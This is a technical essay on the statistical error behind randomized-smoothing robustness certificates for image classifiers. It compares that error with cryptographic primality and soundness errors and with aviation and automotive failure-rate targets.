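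At an α of 10⁻³, showing that failures are rarer than one in a billion takes about 6.9 billion trials without a failure. Cohen and colleagues measured roughly 1.1 milliseconds per pass on ImageNet, and at that speed the trials would take 88 days on one machine. A single failure would invalidate the result. Cutting α to 10⁻⁹ would only triple the time.

A certification error of 10⁻⁹ is therefore easy to misread as a failure rate of one in a billion, such as the limit on catastrophic aircraft failures per flight hour. Reaching that certification error takes about 300,000 passes, while showing by sampling that the failure fraction is that small takes billions.

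The linear growth in sample count also limits smoothing itself, because certifying a large radius requires proving that very few votes dissent. For a radius of 4σ, fewer than one noisy copy in 31,600 can dissent. Proving this at an α of 10⁻³ takes about 218,000 unanimous copies, which Cohen and colleagues round to about 100,000. A radius of 5σ requires a dissenting fraction below one in 3.5 million, which takes about 24 million copies. Extending the radius from 4σ to 5σ therefore takes more than a hundred times as many samples, while cutting the error from 10⁻³ to 2⁻¹²⁸ takes only thirteen times as many. A developer who needs larger radii would do better to train a network that tolerates more noise and raise σ, since the radius is proportional to σ.

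### Ten thousand certificates

If a developer certifies 10,000 inputs at an α of 0.001, which allows at most a 0.1 percent chance of error per certificate, sampling error will invalidate at most 10 certificates on average. In the worst case, with independent noise for each input, it is practically certain to invalidate at least one.

By the union bound, the probability that at least one of m certificates rests on a misleading sample is at most m × α, whether or not the errors are independent. To have 99.9 percent confidence in all 10,000 certificates at once, the developer sets α to 10⁻⁷ for each. Keeping the same largest possible radius then takes 2.3 times as many copies as an α of 0.001 would. With the usual 100,000 copies, that radius falls from 3.81σ to 3.60σ. A million certificates need an α of 10⁻⁹ but only three times as many copies, because the number of copies grows with the logarithm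 of 1/α.

Cohen and colleagues answered the narrower question of how much incorrect certificates might inflate reported accuracy. They subtract α from the share of test images certified, then subtract a further allowance in case more certificates than expected are wrong. They applied this correction to 500 ImageNet images, with α at 0.001 and 99.9 percent confidence. By their formula it comes to about 1.1 percentage points, which would lower a certified accuracy of 49 percent to 48. They describe the difference as negligible, and the corrected and uncorrected curves in their plot almost overlap. Most of the correction comes from the small number of test images. With 10,000 images, it would be about 0.24 points.

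An α of 0.001 is enough for comparing methods, but it doesn't show which certificates are wrong. The fraction of certificates that are false also depends on how many inputs are truly robust. If only 100 of 10,000 inputs are robust at the claimed radius, up to about 10 of the others could receive false certificates on average, so as many as one in eleven of the certificates issued might be false. That worst case is unlikely, because an input whose vote share is well below the threshold has almost no chance of being certified by luck. Still, if a safety argument relies on each certificate individually, there is little reason to accept the risk when a smaller α nearly eliminates it for two or three times the computation.

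### Stopping as soon as the answer is clear

The standard procedure fixes the number of copies in advance, which wastes many of them. Voráček gives an example in which the true probability is 0.5 and the question is whether it exceeds 0.4. After 1,000 copies, the chance of a wrong decision is already about two in a billion, so the other 99,000 copies add almost no certainty.

Checking the votes periodically and stopping when they are good enough breaks the guarantee, because each check is another chance to be misled and a single test at level α already uses the whole error allowance. The same problem arises when a developer runs all 100,000 copies, falls just short of the radius, and tries again with fresh noise. If each attempt has a one in a thousand chance of a false success, a thousand independent attempts have a 63 percent chance of producing at least one.

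Voráček's solution is a confidence sequence, which gives a range for p after every sample. With probability at least 1 − α, all of these ranges contain the true p, so the experimenter can stop sampling at any time. Voráček builds such sequences in two ways.

- The union-bound version recomputes the Clopper–Pearson interval each time the number of samples doubles, and gives the k-th check an error of α/(k(k + 1)). These shares add up to α however long the process runs. The 18th check, at 131,072 samples, gets α/342, and because the cost is logarithmic, the smaller error takes less than twice as many samples as a single test would.
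- The betting version sets up an imaginary game for every candidate value of p, with odds that would be fair if that value were true. A gambler starts with one unit of money and bets on each vote in proportion to the votes so far. If the money in one game ever reaches 1/α, that candidate is discarded. A result called Ville's inequality limits the chance of winning so much in a fair game to α.

Voráček tested both on CIFAR-10, asking only whether each image could be certified at a preset radius. With σ at 1 and α at 0.001, the betting version needed an average of 531 copies to decide at a radius of 0.5, and about 2,170 and 2,130 at radii of 1.25 and 2. An earlier adaptive method by Horváth and colleagues, which tries up to four sample sizes and splits α equally among them, needed between 1,976 and 4,623. The union-bound version needed more copies than the betting version but fewer than Horváth's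 method. The betting version's savings over Horváth's method depend on the network, ranging from 40 to 73 percent in this test and from 17 to 47 percent when Voráček retrained the network and repeated it. Both methods use over 95 percent fewer copies than the customary 100,000.

The saving comes from testing only whether p is above the threshold. Measuring p precisely still takes many copies. When Voráček ran his sequences until the range for p was narrower than 0.01, they used almost 200,000 copies on average, twice the usual number. Inputs whose vote share is close to the threshold also take very long to decide, so a practical system needs a limit after which it abstains.

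For a safety case, the developer often needs only a preset radius, and reducing the error then takes surprisingly few extra copies. If all copies agree, certifying a radius of 2σ takes at least 301 copies at an α of 10⁻³ and 3,856 at 2⁻¹²⁸. The proxy certificates discussed earlier save more than this, but they weaken the guarantee, which a sequential test does not.

Voráček tries to get a tighter bound from the same votes with a randomized Clopper–Pearson interval, which removes the usual conservatism by drawing one extra random number w between 0 and 1. The interval is valid, but after a unanimous vote its lower bound is (α/w)^(1/n). If w falls below α, which happens one time in a thousand when α = 0.001, the interval contains no value of p and nothing limits the radius. A safety assessor could reasonably refuse a certificate whose radius depends on such a draw.

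Liang (2025), in *Enhanced Estimation Techniques for Certified Radii in Randomized Smoothing*, reports that estimating the gap between the two leading labels directly gives tighter radii on CIFAR-10. Certified accuracy improves by 0.3 to 5.5 percent at the smaller radii, and the gains fade as the sample grows. At larger radii, the standard method's accuracy drops to zero, as expected from the cap, while Liang's stays at exactly 53.8 percent from 3.0 to 4.5. This part of the result is probably an error, because a unanimous vote supports only a limited radius under any valid method, and Liang's formula can't raise that limit by half if both methods used the same votes and the same α.

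### Where 100,000 passes are too many

Even when a smaller α adds little computing time, certification can still take prohibitively long. Cohen and colleagues needed 110 seconds per image in 2019. At that rate, certifying all 50,000 images of the ImageNet validation set would take 64 days on one graphics card, which helps explain why they tested 500. Hu and colleagues are right that these long running times have limited the evidence, although Cohen and colleagues did certify the full CIFAR-10 test set of 10,000 images, at 15 seconds each.

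Before deployment, certification is limited mainly by budget, because the noisy copies are independent and a developer can spread them over as many cards as are available. Hu and colleagues trained their largest network on 16 modern cards. Even at the 2019 speed, 16 cards would certify the whole ImageNet validation set in four days at an α of 10⁻³, or in about 51 days at 2⁻¹²⁸. A developer assessing a medical device or an aircraft component might well accept either running time.

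Certificates computed in advance, however, do not cover images that a camera records later. To certify those, the system has to run the procedure on each image as it arrives. A camera that delivers 30 frames a second allows 0.033 seconds per frame, 1/3,300 of the time the full procedure took in 2019. Sequential testing is faster but still too slow. Voráček's betting method took between 0.05 and 0.17 seconds per image on average, for a small network and images of only 32 by 32 pixels. On ImageNet, at 1.1 milliseconds per pass, 2,000 copies would take about 2.2 seconds.

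A hospital scanner can wait 2 seconds, or even 110, before reporting a result, but a car's braking system can't. For braking, a Lipschitz network that certifies each frame in one pass has a practical advantage that no choice of α can offset. One-pass certification has the same advantage when the base classifier is very large, since 100,000 passes at 50 milliseconds each take 83 minutes on a single machine.

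## Is certification error like the soundness error that cryptographers accept?

Many cryptographic checks can accept a false claim by chance. Cryptographers call the largest probability of this the soundness error, and often want it to be at most 2⁻¹²⁸. Digital signatures can rely on such checks, so a supporter of smoothing could argue that a safety case, the structured argument that a system is acceptably safe, can rely on a sampled certificate. The comparison is fair for a single certificate produced honestly, but it gets weaker once we consider who draws the noise, who knows it in advance, and how many attempts they get.

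### A test that some composite numbers pass

RSA, a widely used system for digital signatures, builds each user's key from two secret prime numbers, typically of 1,024 bits or more. Software finds them by picking random odd numbers and testing each one, usually with the Miller–Rabin test. One round of the test on an odd number n works as follows:

1. Write n − 1 as 2^e × d, where d is odd.
2. Pick a random number a between 1 and n − 1, called the base.
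3. Compute a^d, divide by n and keep the remainder. If it is 1 or n − 1, n passes.
4. Otherwise, square the remainder and reduce it by n again, up to e − 1 times. If n − 1 ever appears, n passes. If not, n is certainly composite.

A prime passes for every base, but a composite number passes only for some. For example, 91 = 7 × 13 has d = 45 and passes for 18 of the 90 possible bases. Base 10 is one of them, since 10⁴⁵ leaves a remainder of 90. Base 2 leaves a remainder of 57, which shows that 91 is composite.

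*Prime and Prejudice* (Albrecht, Massimo and colleagues, 2018) cites Monier and Rabin's theorem that a composite number of any cryptographic size passes the Miller–Rabin primality test for at most a quarter of the bases. With independent random bases, a composite number survives t rounds with probability at most (1/4)^t, which is 2⁻¹²⁸ for 64 rounds. This bound holds for every composite number, even one built to be hard to detect.

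### Two error probabilities in one standard

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) lets developers generate RSA primes this way. Its *Digital Signature Standard (DSS)* (FIPS 186-5) sets a minimum number of rounds for each size of prime. The last column below shows how many rounds the worst-case bound of (1/4)^t would require for the stricter error level.

| Size of each prime | Rounds for an error of 2⁻¹⁰⁰ | Rounds for the stricter level | Rounds under the worst-case bound |
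|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 bits | 4 | 5 (2⁻¹¹²) | 56 |
| 1,536 bits | 3 | 4 (2⁻¹²⁸) | 64 |
| 2,048 bits | 2 | 4 (2⁻¹⁴⁴) | 72 |

Four rounds of the Miller–Rabin test guarantee only that a composite number passes with probability at most 1/256. NIST can still put the error at 2⁻¹⁴⁴ because it calculates a different probability, the chance that a randomly chosen number is composite given that it has passed. Most large composite numbers fail for nearly every base, and the exceptions are so rare that a random search almost never finds one.

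NIST warns against confusing these two probabilities. Someone who generates primes usually cares about the chance that a number that passed is composite. Someone checking a number supplied by another party may care more about the chance that a composite number passes. The certification error α is the second kind of probability, because it bounds the chance of a false certificate on any one input, wherever the input came from. The share of issued certificates that are false is different and, as in the earlier example of 10,000 inputs, depends on how many inputs are truly robust.

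NIST also explains why it tolerates an error probability of 2⁻¹⁰⁰. Developers have often used that level in the past, and it may be acceptable for many applications. If a composite number is mistakenly accepted as prime, it affects only one user, and the mistake will soon be discovered because that user's signatures will almost certainly fail to verify. By contrast, a network with a false robustness certificate keeps working normally, and nobody learns of the error until someone finds the adversarial input.

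The same standard approves methods that construct numbers together with a proof that they are prime. The ISO/IEC standard *Information security — Prime number generation* (2020) also covers both kinds of method and sets a maximum error of 2⁻¹⁰⁰ for the probabilistic ones. According to a note in that standard, the "deterministic" methods still use random bits, and the word means only that the output is correct with probability one. The box-splitting method of Li and colleagues is deterministic in this sense.

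### Cheating live and cheating offline

An interactive proof is a conversation in which a prover tries to convince a verifier of a claim. Suppose the prover claims that two pens have different colours, and the verifier is colour-blind. The verifier hides the pens, tosses a coin to decide whether to swap them, shows them again and asks whether they changed places. The prover can always tell if the colours differ, but can only guess if the pens are identical, and is then right half the time. The probability that a false claim passes all 40 rounds of a 40-round test is 2⁻⁴⁰, or about one in a trillion.

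The lecture slides *Zero Knowledge Succinct Arguments* define a proof as sound if no prover, whatever its strategy, can convince the verifier of a false claim except with a probability close to zero. The pen test meets this condition only because the prover cannot see the coin. A prover who knew the tosses in advance would pass every round.

A soundness error of about 2⁻⁴⁰ is common when a cheater must answer a live verifier. At one attempt a second, the cheater would need about 35,000 years on average to succeed. But many modern proofs have no live verifier, and the Fiat–Shamir transformation replaces the verifier's coin tosses with the output of a hash function, which turns the prover's own messages into bits that look random. Kalai (2024) explains in *Succinct Non-Interactive Arguments (SNARGs) for NP* that this is possible because the verifier in such protocols sends only random bits.

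Without a live verifier, a cheater can change a message slightly, recompute the hash and see whether the new challenge is easier. At a billion attempts a second, a cheater would need about 18 minutes on average to beat an error of 2⁻⁴⁰, so designers aim for something near 2⁻¹²⁸. Starknet's *Explore the Full Security Analysis of STARK*, a company's account of its own proof system, describes security as the ratio of an attacker's work to the probability of success. With "96 bits of security", an attacker who does 2⁸⁶ steps of computation succeeds with a probability of at most 2⁻¹⁰. Nethermind's *Fiat-Shamir Security of FRI and Related SNARKs Part 1* says that the Fiat-Shamir transformation can ruin the security of a protocol that gets its small error from parallel repetition, so a designer can't assume that the live protocol's error still applies.

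### The case for the analogy

A supporter of smoothing could compare CERTIFY, the sampling procedure of Cohen and colleagues, to the Miller–Rabin primality test. CERTIFY tests whether the smoothed classifier keeps its answer within a radius R, using random noise drawn by the checker in place of Miller–Rabin's random bases. Its error bound α holds for every input and every base classifier. In that respect, an α of 0.001 is a stronger kind of guarantee than NIST's 2⁻¹⁴⁴, which assumes randomly chosen candidate primes. Unlike a non-interactive proof, CERTIFY also doesn't depend on a hash function behaving as if it were random.

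Repetition also works in the same way. A developer can run CERTIFY 13 times on one input, with fresh noise each time, and keep the smallest of the 13 radii, abstaining if any run abstains or returns a different label. That radius can exceed what the theorem supports only if all 13 runs were misleading, which has probability at most 0.001¹³, or 10⁻³⁹. This probability is below 2⁻¹²⁸. The 13 runs use 1.3 million noisy copies in total, about as much computation as a single run at that error.

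The usual α, roughly 2⁻¹⁰, is about a billion times the error that cryptographic designers accept when a cheater must answer live, and 10²⁷ times NIST's 2⁻¹⁰⁰. But this comparison makes smoothing look worse than it is, because a composite number that passes as prime may make a key worthless, whereas an unlucky draw of noise usually produces a radius that is slightly too large.

In the worked case, the votes that give a radius of 1.145 at an α of 0.001 still support a radius of 1.12 at 2⁻⁴⁰. Barring a one-in-a-trillion draw, the first radius is therefore at most about 2 percent too large. An assessor who has the vote count can compute the radius for a stricter α without running the network again, which is a good reason to publish vote counts along with radii. This also makes the gap between 0.001 and 2⁻¹²⁸ look somewhat less alarming, if the sample is large and the developer draws it honestly.

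### Who gets to try again

Outsiders get many attempts if a system certifies whatever they send it. If an image-screening service certifies every upload at an α of 0.001, an attacker who sends a million pictures could collect up to 1,000 certificates, on average, that rest on misleading noise samples. A competent attacker would also choose pictures whose vote share falls just short of the required level, since these are the most likely to pass by luck. The rarity of such pictures among ordinary photographs therefore wouldn't protect the service.

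Something similar has already gone wrong in primality testing. The developers of OpenSSL, a library that secures much internet traffic, chose the number of test rounds on the assumption that the inputs were random, and documented a failure rate below 2⁻⁸⁰. Albrecht and colleagues built 2,048-bit composite numbers that OpenSSL accepted as prime with probability 1/16. They also point out that if an application silently rejects a bad number, an attacker can keep sending more until one gets through, which would take about 16 attempts here.

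In Botan, another cryptographic library, the caller must state where the number came from. According to its code on Searchfox, an error of 2⁻¹²⁸ requires 4 rounds for a random number of 1,536 bits or more, but 65 rounds for a number that someone may have constructed maliciously. Massimo and Paterson, in *A Performant, Misuse-Resistant API for Primality Testing*, remove this choice. Their test takes a number and returns "composite" or "probably prime", and its guarantee covers all inputs.

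The network's developer can cheat more easily than any outsider, and is in much the same position as the offline cheater. Suppose a customer requires a certified radius of 1.0 with σ at 0.5, which takes 301 unanimous copies at an α of 0.001. An image whose true vote share is 0.97 supports a radius of only 0.94, but about one in 9,600 runs on it will be unanimous. A developer who reruns the procedure until that happens, abandoning each attempt at the first dissenting vote, needs about 320,000 passes, or six minutes at the ImageNet speed that Cohen and colleagues measured. The certificate would look exactly like one from an honest run with an α of 0.001, but this procedure is practically certain to overstate the radius.

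Rerunning is much less effective with the usual 100,000 copies. The same image would then need a vote count about 16 standard deviations above its average to reach the required radius, and no realistic number of attempts would produce one. Fixing a large sample size in advance therefore protects against dishonest reruns as well as chance errors.

This can also happen without any intention to deceive. A developer might restart a crashed run, try a few seeds (the starting values that determine a random-number generator's output) and report the best result, or rerun only the images that narrowly failed. The finished certificate doesn't include the number of earlier attempts.

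### Noise that someone knows in advance

α is valid if the developer settles the network and the input before drawing the noise. If the order is reversed, someone can fit the network or the input to the noise.

Albrecht and colleagues show how this can fail. GNU GMP, a library for arithmetic on large numbers, started its random-number generator from the same state every time, so the bases depended only on the number being tested. The researchers built a 1,024-bit composite number that always passed 15 rounds, the library's recommended minimum. Other libraries picked their bases from a fixed list of primes, and for these the researchers built composite numbers that passed any number of rounds. Extra rounds usually make the test more reliable, but not against an attacker who knows every possible base.

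A smoothed classifier has the same weakness if it adds the same 100 noise patterns to every image. It is then an ordinary deterministic network with 100 branches, and the smoothing theorem does not apply to it. An attacker who knows the patterns can look for a small change that flips most of the 100 votes, even though fresh noise would almost always return the original label. A developer can cause the same problem by repeatedly adjusting a network and checking each version against the same noise, because the versions the developer keeps are partly the ones that suit that noise.

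Zargarbashi and colleagues assume an attacker who may know the network's weights and the original input, but not the noise. They point out that no seed has to stay secret permanently, because the system draws new noise for every query after the attacker has chosen the perturbation. If a developer computes certificates once, before deployment, publishing the seed afterwards is harmless and lets an assessor reproduce every vote.

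### When the generator itself is bad

α also assumes that the noise really is Gaussian. Dahiya, Shumailov and Anderson (2023), in *Machine Learning needs Better Randomness Standards*, studied what happens when an attacker cannot touch the network or the image but can tamper with the random-number generator. They tested 500 images from CIFAR-10 with σ at 0.25, 10,000 copies per image and an α of 0.001.

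They first replaced the Gaussian noise with noise of another shape, and then made smaller changes inside the generator of NumPy, a widely used numerical library. Some of these changes made the noise lopsided, and others changed how strongly it bunched around zero. With the most lopsided noise, the certified radius of 28 percent of the images grew by at least half, counting only images that kept their predicted label. To show what that means, they cite Cohen and colleagues, who found on ImageNet that an attack succeeded with a probability of 17 percent at 1.5 times the certified radius and 53 percent at twice the radius.

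The 28 percent result is more worrying than the paper's headline figure, a radius overstated 81 times. That figure is less dramatic than it sounds, because with 10,000 noisy copies and σ at 0.25, no certificate can exceed about 0.8, so the correct radius for that image must have been below 0.01.

Dahiya and colleagues also argue that such tampering is hard to detect. That seems true of the mild versions but doubtful for the strong ones. The lopsided noise that did the most damage cut the number of correct answers from 374 to 314 out of 500, which a developer who knew the network's usual accuracy would probably notice. The milder changes left accuracy nearly intact but did less harm. With the mildest lopsided noise, the radius grew by at least half for 9 percent of images.

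Dahiya and colleagues ran NIST's statistical tests for randomness on tampered random-number generators. Three of the tests detected every tampered generator when run on a million bits at a time, but they mostly missed the mildest changes in streams of up to about 100,000 bits. NIST's recommended minimum for these tests is only 100 bits. The Shapiro–Wilk test, which checks whether values follow a bell curve, used 5,000 samples and missed only the mildest of the changes that bunched the noise around zero. That change still raised the certified radius by at least half for 7 percent of images. Certifying one CIFAR-10 image with 10,000 copies uses about 31 million noise values, so a developer has far more data for such checks than these experiments used.

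A smaller α gives no protection if the noise has the wrong shape. A certificate at 2⁻¹²⁸ is then as unreliable as one at 0.001, because both rest on the same false assumption. Dahiya and colleagues cite Dual EC as a precedent for tampering. It is a random number generator that the US National Security Agency weakened and NIST standardised for use in cryptography. A programming error that distorted the noise would have the same effect as tampering.

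### Making the bound hold

Most of these problems are easy to fix. Before any certification run, the developer can freeze the network, the inputs, the number of copies, α and the code. The seed should then come from an assessor or a public source, such as a lottery draw on an agreed later date. A seed that the developer announces in advance is weaker evidence, because the developer could have privately tried thousands first.

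A developer without an assessor could compute the seed by hashing the network's weights, as in Fiat–Shamir. The developer could then no longer choose the seed freely, but could still get a new one by altering a weight imperceptibly, as often as computing power allows. α must therefore be small enough to keep the total error low across all those attempts. With an α of 2⁻¹²⁸, the total error is at most 2⁻⁶⁸ even after 2⁶⁰ attempts. In the worked case, reaching that α takes about 18 times the usual number of copies, a modest increase given that no one then has to trust the developer's account of how many runs there were.

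At run time, the system needs fresh noise for each query, from a generator that an attacker cannot predict. NIST makes a similar demand for RSA primes, where the random bits must come from a generator at least as strong as the key. Dahiya and colleagues warn that unpredictable bits are not enough for smoothing, which also needs noise that accurately follows a Gaussian distribution, because an attacker could tamper with the step that turns uniform bits into Gaussian values. They recommend running several normality tests on about 100,000 samples of the finished noise, since no single test reliably detected all the changes they made to it. They concede that continuous testing during operation is impractical, as NIST's suite takes hours. For certificates computed in advance, an assessor can repeat the sampling on another machine with independently written software, which would expose a fault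 or tampering in either system.

### Is a probabilistic proof a proof?

Mathematicians and philosophers have argued since the 1970s over whether a result with a known chance of error can count as a proof. Michael Rabin used his probabilistic version of Miller's primality test, now called the Miller–Rabin test, to identify 2⁴⁰⁰ − 593 as the largest prime below 2⁴⁰⁰. The chance of error was far too small to matter in practice, but some mathematicians objected that he had strong evidence for a theorem but no proof.

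Richard De Millo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis argued in *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* (1979) that mathematicians come to trust a theorem because colleagues read the proof, simplify it and use the result elsewhere. They thought the long, tedious proofs that formal verification produces for computer programs could not give the same confidence, because those proofs receive no such attention. Supporters of verification replied that interested readers are unnecessary because a machine can check every step of a formal proof. If De Millo and colleagues are right, their argument also counts against deterministic certificates, since nobody reads the bounds that a verification tool computes for a network with millions of parameters.

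In *The Epistemic Status of Probabilistic Proof* (1997), Don Fallis argued that mathematicians have no good reason, as far as knowledge is concerned, to reject probabilistic proofs. Lack of certainty can't be the reason, he said, because mathematicians accept long conventional proofs that may well contain mistakes. Kenny Easwaran replied in *Probabilistic Proofs and Transferability* (2009) that an expert can be convinced by a conventional proof just from reading it, but the reader of a probabilistic proof must also trust that its author chose the random numbers at random. For 91, a dishonest author could list the 18 bases for which the number passes the test and leave out the other 72.

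Easwaran's objection seems right, and it applies equally to smoothing. A file of 100,000 recorded votes looks the same whether it came from the developer's first run or thousandth. The objection is much weaker when the assessor supplies the seed or repeats the sampling, because the assessor then doesn't have to trust anyone else about the randomness.

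## How does certification error relate to failure-rate targets in aircraft and cars?

Aviation regulators expect a catastrophic failure of an airliner's systems to happen no more than about once in a billion flight hours. The usual certification error of one in a thousand is not directly comparable to that target, although the number is a million times larger. The target is a rate per flight hour, while the certification error is the chance that one round of sampling gives a false certificate. Safety standards also exclude design flaws from the hourly calculation, and a false certificate is more like a design flaw than a broken part.

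### Where one in a billion comes from

US practice for airliners follows the Federal Aviation Administration's (FAA's) *System Design and Analysis* (2024), an advisory circular that describes one accepted way to comply with the federal rule on aircraft systems. The FAA classifies failure conditions by the harm they could do and sets a different limit on the average probability per flight hour for each class.

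| Class | Typical effect | Allowed probability per flight hour, in order of magnitude |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew, some discomfort for passengers | 10⁻³ or less |
| Major | Significantly smaller safety margins, possible injuries | 10⁻⁵ or less |
| Hazardous | Crew too overloaded to rely on, or a few people seriously hurt or killed | 10⁻⁷ or less |
| Catastrophic | Several deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft | 10⁻⁹ or less |

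The last figure goes back to the certification of Concorde in the 1960s. British regulators put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours and guessed that a tenth of them came from faults in aircraft systems. They concluded that such faults should cause fewer than one severe accident in ten million hours. Adding up the rates of every possible catastrophic failure to check this was impractical, so they assumed that an aircraft has at most 100 such failures and gave each an equal share of the limit, 10⁻⁹ per hour.

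Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, calculate that a system just meeting the target has about a 10 percent chance of causing at least one catastrophic failure in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years. Since an aircraft has many such systems, they don't think the requirement is unreasonable.

### Meeting the number is not enough

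The FAA warns that its probability values "should not be applied independently of the qualitative guidance". An applicant who calculates a probability below 10⁻⁹ still fails if experience shows that the failure can happen. A calculation alone is generally not enough, because the data and assumptions behind it are too uncertain.

Whatever the calculated probability, designers must assume that any single part can fail on any flight and show that the result would not be catastrophic. The only exceptions are failures that any experienced engineer would agree won't occur, and designers may not use probabilities to argue for an exception. Multiple failures count as a single failure unless designers can show that they are independent.

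These rules would limit the use of a neural network regardless of its certificates. If one wrong output could bring down the aircraft by itself, neither a lower certification error α nor a deterministic certificate would help, because the computer running the network could still break and the certified answer could still be wrong. Running the same network on two computers protects against a failed chip, but both copies would make the same mistake on the same image.

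The FAA leaves sabotage out of the external events that its probability analysis covers, and lists separate industry documents on security. An aircraft has a measurable chance of meeting icing or a strong crosswind, but there is no known hourly rate at which someone will put an adversarial pattern in front of its camera. Resistance to deliberate attack, the main thing a worst-case certificate offers, therefore does not fit naturally into the 10⁻⁹ calculation.

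### Design errors and development assurance

The FAA defines a failure as an event that stops a part from working as intended, and an error as a mistake, for example in a requirement or a line of code. Errors can cause failures, but the agency doesn't count them as failures. This is because wear and design flaws behave differently. A worn bearing breaks at an unpredictable moment, but records from thousands of similar bearings show how often that happens, so engineers call this a random failure and give it a rate. A design flaw is present in every copy from the first day and causes a failure whenever the right conditions arise, which engineers call a systematic failure.

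For complex systems, the FAA accepts development assurance, which means planned checks throughout development to find and correct errors. The checks get stricter as the possible harm increases. For software, the agency recognises the industry standard DO-178C, which has five levels, from A, for software that could contribute to a catastrophe, to E, for software with no effect on safety. At level A, developers must trace requirements through to code and tests, and people other than the programmers must check much of the work. Tests must show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. A supplement, DO-333, allows formal proofs to replace some testing.

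Meeting level A does not give software a failure rate. In *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, Daniels and Tudor (2022) quote DO-178C's warning that a software level "does not imply the assignment of a failure rate". They agree because they think a program's past record can be badly misleading. Suppose a program that mishandles 29 February starts running on 1 March 2016. By 28 February 2020 it has run for 35,040 hours without a fault, and it fails the next day.

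Littlewood and Strigini take the opposite view. A program always fails on the same inputs, but nobody knows when those inputs will arrive, so its failures are still uncertain. They think it is unreasonable to exempt software from having a numerical target when every other risk on the aircraft has one.

The DO-178C position weakens Levy and Perl's proposal, discussed earlier, for a statistical certificate for regulators. They model it on aviation and cite the 10⁻⁹ limit for flight control as evidence that regulators can verify a numerical threshold for highly complex systems. But that limit applies to the whole function, and the calculation behind it uses the failure rates of physical parts and includes none for software. They also point out that no commercial airline crash has been attributed to a failure of DO-178-certified software. Even if that is right, a disciplined process deserves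 the credit, since nobody measured the software's failure rates in advance.

Daniels and Tudor report that at least one regulator, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), would not accept development and quality assurance as the only protection against a shared error that disables all flight controls. EASA has promoted dissimilar software, in which separate teams write different programs for the same task.

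### The same division in cars

ISO 26262, the functional-safety standard for road vehicles, covers hazards from malfunctioning electrical and electronic systems. Developers assign each hazard an Automotive Safety Integrity Level from A to D, with D the most demanding, based on how badly it could injure people, how often the driving situation arises and how easily the driver or others could avoid the harm. The target for random hardware failures is fewer than 10⁻⁸ per hour at level D and fewer than 10⁻⁷ per hour at levels B and C. The standard sets no target rate for systematic failures, including software bugs. Instead, it specifies design, review and testing methods that become stricter at higher levels.

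A camera network that mistakes a white lorry for bright sky may have no broken part and no bug. Another standard, ISO 21448, covers this kind of hazard, where the system works as designed but the design can't cope with the situation. The developer chooses an acceptance criterion, such as causing no more deaths than human drivers do. The developer then sets a validation target, which is the amount of evidence needed to support the claim that the system meets the criterion, such as a distance driven without a dangerous event.

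Roughly one person dies per 100 million miles driven on American roads. A developer relying on driving alone would need about 300 million miles without a death to claim, with 95 percent confidence, a rate no worse than this. Developers also use simulation and tests of scenes they know to be difficult. A robustness certificate can support the argument that small disturbances won't cause a misreading, but it doesn't show how often cars encounter scenes that the network gets wrong.

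### Why testing cannot reach the target

ISO 26262 is based on IEC 61508, a general standard for safety-related electronic systems. An annex to IEC 61508, which Daniels and Tudor reproduce, lists how long previously used software must have run without failure to qualify for each safety level. The highest level, which covers dangerous failure rates from 10⁻⁹ up to 10⁻⁸ per hour, requires 4.6 billion failure-free hours for 99 percent confidence, or 3 billion for 95 percent.

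These figures follow the rule for counting failure-free trials, with hours in place of trials. The failure-free time needed is ln(1/α)/λ, where λ is the claimed failure rate. With α = 0.01 and λ = 10⁻⁹ per hour, this is 4.6 billion hours, or about 525,000 years for one machine. The annex is guidance, not a requirement.

In 1993 two pairs of researchers separately examined whether better statistics could avoid such long tests. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli begin with the simplest test, running many copies of a system until one fails. If the system has a 10⁻⁹ probability of failing during a ten-hour flight, its mean time to failure is about ten billion hours. Even with 10,000 copies running at once, the first failure would take 114 years on average, and a single failure would be weak evidence.

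Developers can also fix bugs as they appear and extrapolate the improvement. Butler and Finelli applied this method to records from six experimental programs. In one of them, the chance of failure per input fell from 0.98 after the first fix to 0.0008 after the sixth. If that trend continued, the developers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the flight-control target, and finding the last of them would take about 340,000 years.

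Redundancy looks more promising, but independently written programs can still share errors. If three such programs vote, the system fails only when at least two are wrong on the same input. Suppose each program fails on one input in a million. If the failures are independent, the system fails on about three inputs in a trillion. But when Knight and Leveson had 27 versions of the same program written and ran them on a million inputs, they found many more shared errors than independence predicts. Some inputs are harder than others, so different teams tend to make mistakes on the same ones.

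Butler and Finelli add that testers may never notice the shared errors. Suppose each version fails once in 100,000 hours, and two versions fail together once in ten million hours. A century of testing would probably show no joint failure. A tester who then assumed that the versions fail independently would estimate the system's failure probability at 3 × 10⁻¹⁰ per hour, which is more than 300 times too low.

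Littlewood and Strigini reach a similar conclusion by asking what someone with no prior opinion should believe. After t₀ hours without failure, this person should put the chance of surviving another t hours at t₀/(t₀ + t), so a thousand failure-free hours give only even odds of another thousand. Even odds of a billion failure-free hours require either a billion already observed or strong reasons for confidence at the start. A good development method helps only modestly. If all ten of its previous projects succeeded, the same reasoning gives the next one an 11/12 chance of success.

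Bishop, in *Does Software have to be Ultra Reliable in Safety Critical Systems?*, also finds that testing can limit the rate of unsafe failures, but not to the level that avionics require. Strigini (2025), in *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight*, says that the expensive analyses behind claims of extremely improbable accidents are often wrong.

An image classifier that keeps no memory between images is easier to test than flight software in one respect, because testers can feed it images as fast as the hardware allows. At ten images a second, 4.6 billion hours of operation amount to about 1.7 × 10¹⁴ images. At 1.1 milliseconds per pass, 1,000 graphics cards could process them in about six years. But no developer could collect that many labelled images that represent what the system will meet on the road.

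### A false certificate has no hourly rate

Suppose a developer certifies 10,000 road images before a car goes on sale, and an unlucky draw of noise makes one certified radius too large. That certificate is equally wrong however long the car is driven, and it is wrong in every car that uses the network. So dividing the 0.001 error probability by a number of hours would give a meaningless figure. In the safety standards' terms, the overstated radius is an error in the evidence. The weakness it hides is a systematic flaw that was in the network before any sampling.

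α doesn't measure how likely a false certificate is to cause harm. For harm to occur, the car would have to meet a scene almost identical to the certified image, altered in a harmful direction by an amount between the true radius and the claimed one. Random noise would almost never do this, and an attacker would find it easier to target one of the many images that have no certificate. Certificates for test images mostly support a general claim that the network is stable, so one false certificate among 10,000 hardly weakens the argument.

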